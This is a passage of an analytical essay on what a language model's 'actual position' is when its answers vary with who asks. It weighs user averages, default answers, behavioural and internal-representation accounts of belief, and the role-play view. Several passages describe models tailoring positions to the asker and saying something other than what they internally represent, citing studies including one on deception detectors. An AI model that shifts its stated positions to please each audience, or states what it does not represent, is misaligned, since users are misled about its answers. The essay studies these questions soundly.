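Testing a model on new cases can rule out some explanations of its decisions. *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (2026) argues that a claim about a decision rule needs evidence from cases where that rule and similar rules predict different behaviour. For example, if a conservative says he likes the Democrat's bill, the model's response would show whether it follows the party label or what the asker wants. But any finite set of cases leaves some rules that predict the same behaviour in all of them and different behaviour elsewhere.

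A prompt with no audience would separate the three rows most cleanly, because the model's own weight would show up as 0.8, 1.4 or 0. But Törnberg and Schimmel's search for a neutral asker suggests that there is probably no such prompt.

### Four meanings of "the actual position"

Suppose a model supports a higher minimum wage in 85% of its answers to progressives and 30% of its answers to conservatives. People who ask for the model's actual position could mean at least four things.

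They could mean the average over its users. With equal numbers of progressives and conservatives, this is 57.5%. If 80% of users are progressives, it is 0.8 × 85 + 0.2 × 30 = 74%. The model counts as a supporter overall whenever progressives make up more than about 36% of its users, so its position could reverse because the mix of users changed. This average is useful for estimating a product's influence on public debate, but it may not describe any actual conversation.

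A model's "stated position" could mean its default answer, which is easy to measure and repeat but may not lie in the middle of the model's range. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) had five models compare 15 countries on traits such as which has "better vibes". They asked the question either on its own or as part of writing a news article, a school essay, a Reddit post or a video script. Relative to its own average, each model leaned towards the generally richer countries of the Global North when asked the bare question and towards the Global South in the video script. Trhlik and colleagues conclude that the neutral prompt is a context of its own, not an average of the others. The tasks differ in more than their intended reader, so the study doesn't isolate audience-tracking, but it does show that an auditor who used only the bare question would have misjudged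 each model's usual lean.

A third meaning is the part of the model's answers that stays the same whoever asks. In the wage example, the model supports the increase at least 30% of the time and opposes it at least 15% of the time for every asker, so 45% of its answers could be independent of the asker, while the other 55% change with the asker. Adding more kinds of asker can only shrink the constant part, so its size depends on how many the researcher tries. Constancy also isn't a sign of conviction. In Trhlik and colleagues' experiment, the country rankings of the smallest model, Llama 3.1 8B, changed least across contexts, and those of Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed most. The small model may have made less use of the context.

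Finally, "what drives its decisions" could mean whatever governs choices that have consequences. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) tries to measure this by making a model carry out the task it picks. Economists use similar designs with people, who have a reason to choose honestly when they get what they choose. It is unclear whether doing a task is any burden to a model. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) point out that a related method has a similar problem, since researchers can offer a model a bet but can't pay it, and it might not care about money even if they could.

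A hiring model's choice affects a job applicant whether or not the model has anything at stake, so for auditors, consequences for other people seem the most important of the four meanings. This meaning may still not identify a single position. If the model weighs an applicant's university differently for two managers, both weights influence choices that affect applicants.

### Belief as a pattern of behaviour

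Philosophers disagree about what it takes to hold a position. Schwitzgebel, in *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots “Believe”*, argues that a belief is a robust pattern in how someone tends to act, think and feel. Someone who believes that plaid dungarees are hideous will say so if asked, refuse to wear them and think less of the taste of a friend who buys them. On his view, it doesn't matter what happens in her brain to produce this pattern. Since nobody knows whether language models have experiences, he proposes the term "belief*" for the outward part of the pattern. A model would believe* that Paris is the capital of France if it consistently said so when asked and often relied on it in other answers.

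On this view, a model can adjust to its audience to some extent and still have a settled belief. Someone who hates plaid dungarees may tactfully not say so to a friend who is proud of a new pair, and this doesn't count against her belief. Likewise, a model could soften its tone for a conservative while keeping its position on wages. But Schwitzgebel argues in *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs* that such excuses must have a limit, because otherwise any belief would be compatible with any behaviour. He would reject an excuse that makes the description of the belief useless for prediction. If the model opposes the increase in 70% of its answers to conservatives and all of those answers are excused as tact, "the model supports a higher minimum wage" would no longer predict what a large share of users will hear.

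The same essay describes Juliet, a philosophy professor who sincerely argues that all races are equally intelligent but is surprised when a black student makes a clever remark. Some philosophers say she believes what she argues, some say her reactions reveal her real belief, and others say she switches between the two beliefs or holds both. Schwitzgebel thinks it is wrong to say either that she has the belief or that she lacks it, and that a careful observer should describe when she acts as if she believes it and when she doesn't. A simple yes or no can still be enough for a particular purpose, such as predicting which side she will take in a debate.

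A model whose choices contradict its stated position resembles Juliet. A model that changes with the asker is more like another of his examples, Tim, who is stubborn on weekdays and compliant at weekends. Once we know this pattern, we learn nothing more by asking whether Tim is really stubborn. The regression describes a similar pattern for a model, but only for the askers and cases it covers.

Some evidence suggests that attributing beliefs to models helps predict what they do. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) tested whether a model's different outputs fit a single underlying state of belief. Highly capable models were coherent enough for such a state to predict their behaviour well. Early models often weren't, and the tests covered only single decisions. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) also treats beliefs as tools for prediction, but warns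 that they are harder to attribute to models than to people or animals, because a change of context easily alters them and models often read a description of a situation as an instruction to play a role.

### Belief as a representation inside the model

Herrmann and Levinstein doubt that researchers can find stable beliefs in models from behaviour alone. They propose looking for an internal representation of truth, and they set four requirements that it can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

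- *Accuracy* means that it gives mostly correct verdicts on questions where the model should know the answer.
- *Coherence* means that its verdicts are consistent, so that a sentence and its negation don't both count as true, and that rephrasing a sentence makes no difference.
- *Uniformity* means that the same method of reading it works across subjects.
- *Use* means that the model relies on it when producing its output, which researchers can test by altering it.

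Each of these is too weak alone. In the researchers' earlier work, probes that were more than 80% accurate on simple facts fell to between 40 and 60% when negated sentences were added. Coherence can't identify belief either, because labeling sentences by "most Westerners believe this" can be as consistent as labeling them by "this is true".

On this account, a model could represent one answer and say another, so a study could in principle separate belief from accommodation. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, report a similar gap. Prompting a model to play a character with outdated beliefs changed its statements but had little effect on its internal representation of truth, while some kinds of training changed both.

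Opinions are harder to study this way because accuracy can only be tested on settled questions, and Herrmann and Levinstein exclude claims like "Keynesian economics is broadly correct" from their tests. To read a model's view of the minimum wage, researchers would have to find the representation using facts and trust that it works the same way for contested claims. Herrmann and Levinstein cite weak evidence that even the first step may fail, since the direction that encodes truth can differ between positive and negative sentences about cities. If the question is what the state ought to do, there may be no fact for the representation to match.

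### If there are only characters

*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (2023) goes further and questions whether the positions belong to a single speaker. On its account, a chat model maintains a range of characters that fit the conversation so far and narrows that range as the conversation continues. A conservative cue would then make some characters more likely than others, with no hidden speaker adjusting its real opinion to please the user.

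Characters may still share something that comes from the model. *ANIMASK* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) simulated stories from books and scripts, and compared each character's actions with what the model did at the same point without the persona. In about three-quarters of choices, the model's default was already something the persona would accept, although a persona that accepts a wide range of actions would match almost any default. Where they differed, the model tended to be more cautious than the character. Caution that persists across many roles looks like a disposition of the model. But if Marks and colleagues are right, the behaviour without a persona may also belong to a character, the ordinary assistant.

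If the model only plays characters, the weights of 1.4 and 0.2 in the wage example describe how the characters it tends to play for progressives and conservatives make decisions. The weights would predict those decisions just as well, but the model would have no preference of its own for a better experiment to find.
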